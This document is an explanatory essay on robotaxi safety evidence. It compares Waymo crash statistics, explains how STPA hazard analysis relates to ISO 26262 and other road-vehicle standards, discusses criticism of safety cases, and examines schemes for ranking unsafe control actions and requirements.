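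Self-driving car companies had to report scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention to the police, whereas human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. To account for this difference, Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of them. This method is subjective, but the judgements were the researchers' rather than Waymo's. They still depended on Waymo for its mileage.

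The result rests on 64 driverless crashes, or 1.28 per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own page reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different kinds of crash and different years, but a single percentage for "robotaxi safety" would hide the difference.

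Part of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify federal crash reports and found that 52% of driverless vehicles in crashes had nobody inside. Among crashes serious enough to compare, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human-driven ones. When Jang counted only occupied robotaxis, the driverless figure rose to 44%, which closed about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and its airbag crashes fell by as much as its injury crashes, which is good evidence that empty cars don't explain the whole reduction.

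The records are also relevant to a hazard from the robotaxi analysis, in which the car slows too sharply for the vehicle behind it. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. The smaller reduction could mean that the cars sometimes stop in ways that surprise people, or only that a robotaxi can't prevent other drivers' inattention. The cars were still hit less often than human drivers, so they are meeting the constraint against slowing too sharply at least as well as people do.

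Crash records leave out several dangers in the earlier cases. Waymo's comparison includes only collisions involving contact with its own car, so it would miss a crash between two other vehicles avoiding a stalled robotaxi. It also wouldn't count a car that delays an ambulance during a power cut, or one that passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child.

For most other companies there is no crash rate, because they must report crashes but not miles driven. IIHS attributed 50 police-reportable crashes to Cruise and 10 to Zoox, but could not say whether either number was high. Its president, David Harkey, considers the federal data inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. Jang's method compares only the mix of crash types, so it doesn't need mileage but can't show how often crashes happen.

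### How STPA fits the road-vehicle standards

Before release, engineers rely on standards. Five of them matter most here.

| Standard | What it covers | What STPA can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2011, second edition 2018) | Harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems | Hazardous situations to rate, and causes beyond broken parts |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards without a fault, such as the limits of a sensor or foreseeable misuse | Scenarios in which every part works as specified |
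| SAE J3187 (2022) | Guidance on doing an STPA | It describes the method itself |
| UL 4600 (2020) | Safety cases for vehicles that drive without human supervision | Hazards and scenarios that the argument has to answer |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety of AI in road vehicles | Control loops for data, training and release |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (S0 to S3), exposure to the situation in which it is dangerous (E0 to E4), and controllability, meaning how easily the people involved can avoid the harm (C0 to C3). The combination determines an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, or no ASIL. If none of the ratings is zero, engineers can find the level by adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

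If a robotaxi's electronics fail so that it does not brake for a pedestrian, the pedestrian could die, so severity is S3. Pedestrians often cross in front of city cars, so exposure is E4. Nobody in the robotaxi can brake, so controllability is C3. The three ratings add up to 10, so the braking function needs ASIL D.

For a test car with an operator, an analyst might rate controllability C1, assuming that almost every operator would brake in time. This lowers the total to 8, or ASIL B. At Uber this assumption would have been badly wrong, and managers had evidence of that in the phone violations. The rating's accuracy depends on the analyst's model of the operator, which STPA examines explicitly.

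The ASIL does not measure how likely the software is to be wrong. ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, such as fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours for ASIL D. For software, it calls for stricter development methods at higher levels but sets no target failure rate. Leveson agrees with the standard on not setting one.

STPA and ISO 26262 define hazards differently. In ISO 26262, a hazard is a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, so Uber's one-second hold on braking would not count, because the engineers intended it. Abidi Nasri (2018) combined the two approaches in a bachelor's thesis at Stuttgart, *Application of STPA methodology to an automotive system*. The engineer finds unsafe control actions with STPA, rates them as ISO 26262 requires, and then looks for their causes. Applying this method to a Daimler cruise control revealed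 causes missing from the company's earlier analysis, and two Daimler experts found it useful and easy to learn. But two experts are a small sample, and the thesis supervisor, Abdulkhaleq, had run the student experiment that favoured STPA.

ISO 21448 is a closer match. It would cover two of the four scenarios for the invented robotaxi, the salt on the lidar window and the software that discards a pedestrian's earlier positions, because the electronics work as designed in both. Air in the brake lines is a hydraulic fault, so ISO 26262 deals with it mainly through the electronics that should detect it. The managers' outdated maintenance interval fits best in a UL 4600 safety case, which has to consider how a company maintains its vehicles. A company that followed only ISO 26262 could miss most of these scenarios.

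None of these standards is a law, and no road-vehicle law appears to require STPA. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which don't prescribe a method of hazard analysis. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, lists STPA, along with fault trees and FMEA, as a possible basis for the manufacturer's safety analysis, but accepts any similar process.

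### Are safety cases worth having?

Safety cases turn the results of analysis and testing into a decision. Waymo bases its claim that a release is safe enough on a safety case, and later uses the crash record to check whether the process worked. Chris Hobbs (2015) notes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that ISO 26262 requires a safety case.

Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, argued against relying on safety cases. Her main complaint is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. People who have to argue that a car is safe will collect reasons why it is. Hobbs reports research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce.

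In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson also disputed another of Leveson's claims, that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates, and called it bold. Dangerous industries may adopt safety cases because they are dangerous, so even a correct comparison of rates would not show that safety cases did harm. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who study safety cases, answer that some objections rest on false premises, such as that engineers write the case only at the end of development, but they accept confirmation bias as a credible concern.

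An STPA can counter some of the bias in a safety case if different people do the analysis. The people writing the case try to show that the car is safe, while the analysts look for ways it could hurt someone, and the company is not allowed to release the car until the case addresses every scenario the analysts find. If the same team does both, it has a reason to stop looking early.

Engineers also need to check a safety case once the cars are on the road. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) describes how they attach measurable indicators to the claims in a case to see whether its assumptions still hold. The chance of missing a pedestrian can't be measured directly while the car is driving, so the paper suggests substitutes such as the network's own uncertainty, the weather and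 the time of day. Leveson's leading indicators serve the same purpose, although she distrusts safety cases.

### Ranking a list of hundreds

Before anyone argues about release, a company has to deal with the findings of a long analysis, and it can't deal with several hundred at once. The air-taxi team developed two ranking schemes, one for unsafe control actions and one for requirements.

*A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) scores control actions using 20 grades of loss severity. Representatives of the regulator, the air traffic service, an aircraft operator and a landing-site company agreed on the order of the losses. Each action takes the score of the worst loss it could lead to. Holding an air taxi in the air until its battery runs out scores 20, the maximum, because people could die. The framework combines this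 score with the influence of the controller involved and experts' scores for how critical, controllable and detectable the action is.

Severity scores don't require probabilities, which fits STPA's assumption of the worst case. But the order of losses is a choice that deserves scrutiny. A complete loss of customer satisfaction scores 16 and a minor injury scores 10, so an action that threatens only the business can outrank one that causes a minor injury.

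The team also used the ranking to decide what to examine next, so it did not work out how the 200 or so actions ranked below high priority might come about. A low-risk rating had similarly helped the wrong constant get through on the Titan launch.

For requirements, Chen and colleagues add up four weighted factors:

score = 0.4 × type + 0.3 × likelihood + 0.15 × time + 0.15 × cost

"Type" scores are highest for designs that eliminate a cause, lower for those that only warn about it, and lowest for training and procedures. Quick and cheap requirements score higher on time and cost. "Likelihood" is 1 if existing regulations don't cover the requirement and 0 if they do, on the assumption that a cause is likely to occur unless regulations cover it.

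This scheme reintroduces a guessed probability. Whether a rule exists is a fact, but it is weak evidence of how often something happens. Texas law required drivers to stop for school buses long before Waymo's cars passed them, so the scheme would have rated that danger as unlikely. Conversely, a danger that no rule covers may almost never occur.

The weights can also score fixes in the wrong order. Suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1. A redesign that eliminates a cause but is slow, expensive and already required by regulation scores 0.4, while a new training leaflet that is quick, cheap and not yet required scores 0.6. The redesign might still come first in the final ranking, which also depends on the priority of the underlying control action.

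To reduce subjectivity, Chen and colleagues vary the experts' scores by 10% in repeated random simulations and average the resulting ranks. This shows whether small differences of opinion would change the ranking. The simulations can't correct an error that all the experts share, and if the variation is proportional, a likelihood of 0 stays at 0 in every run.

Engineers have to rank dangers somehow, and a published formula is better than a manager's unexplained preference. A scheme closer to Leveson's definition of risk would replace likelihood with the strength of the existing controls. A danger guarded by an independent hardware interlock could wait, while one guarded only by a person's attention would move up the list, even if it was expected to occur rarely. Rating the controls also takes judgement, but another engineer can check the rating against the design.

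### What each kind of evidence can show

Crash rates include injuries from hazards that analysts missed, if those injuries happen often enough to show up in the total. An STPA covers only what its analysts put in. Crash rates also show whether a requirement reduced harm, whereas an STPA gives only reasons to expect that it will.

An analysis can reveal a danger before it hurts anyone and show how it arises and who could prevent it. The school-bus flaw did not appear in the crash record because no child had been hit, and it would have been wrong to wait until one was.

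STPA and statistical testing work best when applied to the same question. If an STPA identifies "the car drives on while a school bus is loading" as an unsafe control action, the company can count encounters with loading buses instead of miles. By the formula above, about 3,000 encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the car passes fewer than one loading bus in a thousand. The encounters must resemble those in normal service, but a large fleet could collect them in weeks and repeat the test after each major release. Many of the events that lead to deaths can be counted this way, much sooner than the deaths themselves.

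The crash rate and the analysis will sometimes disagree. If the crash rate is low but the analysis shows an unresolved hazard, the company can keep the service running except in the situation where the hazard arises. Austin's school district asked Waymo for this kind of limit during school hours. If the analysis looks complete but crashes are frequent, the analysis is missing something, and engineers should re-examine it before they trust its other conclusions.
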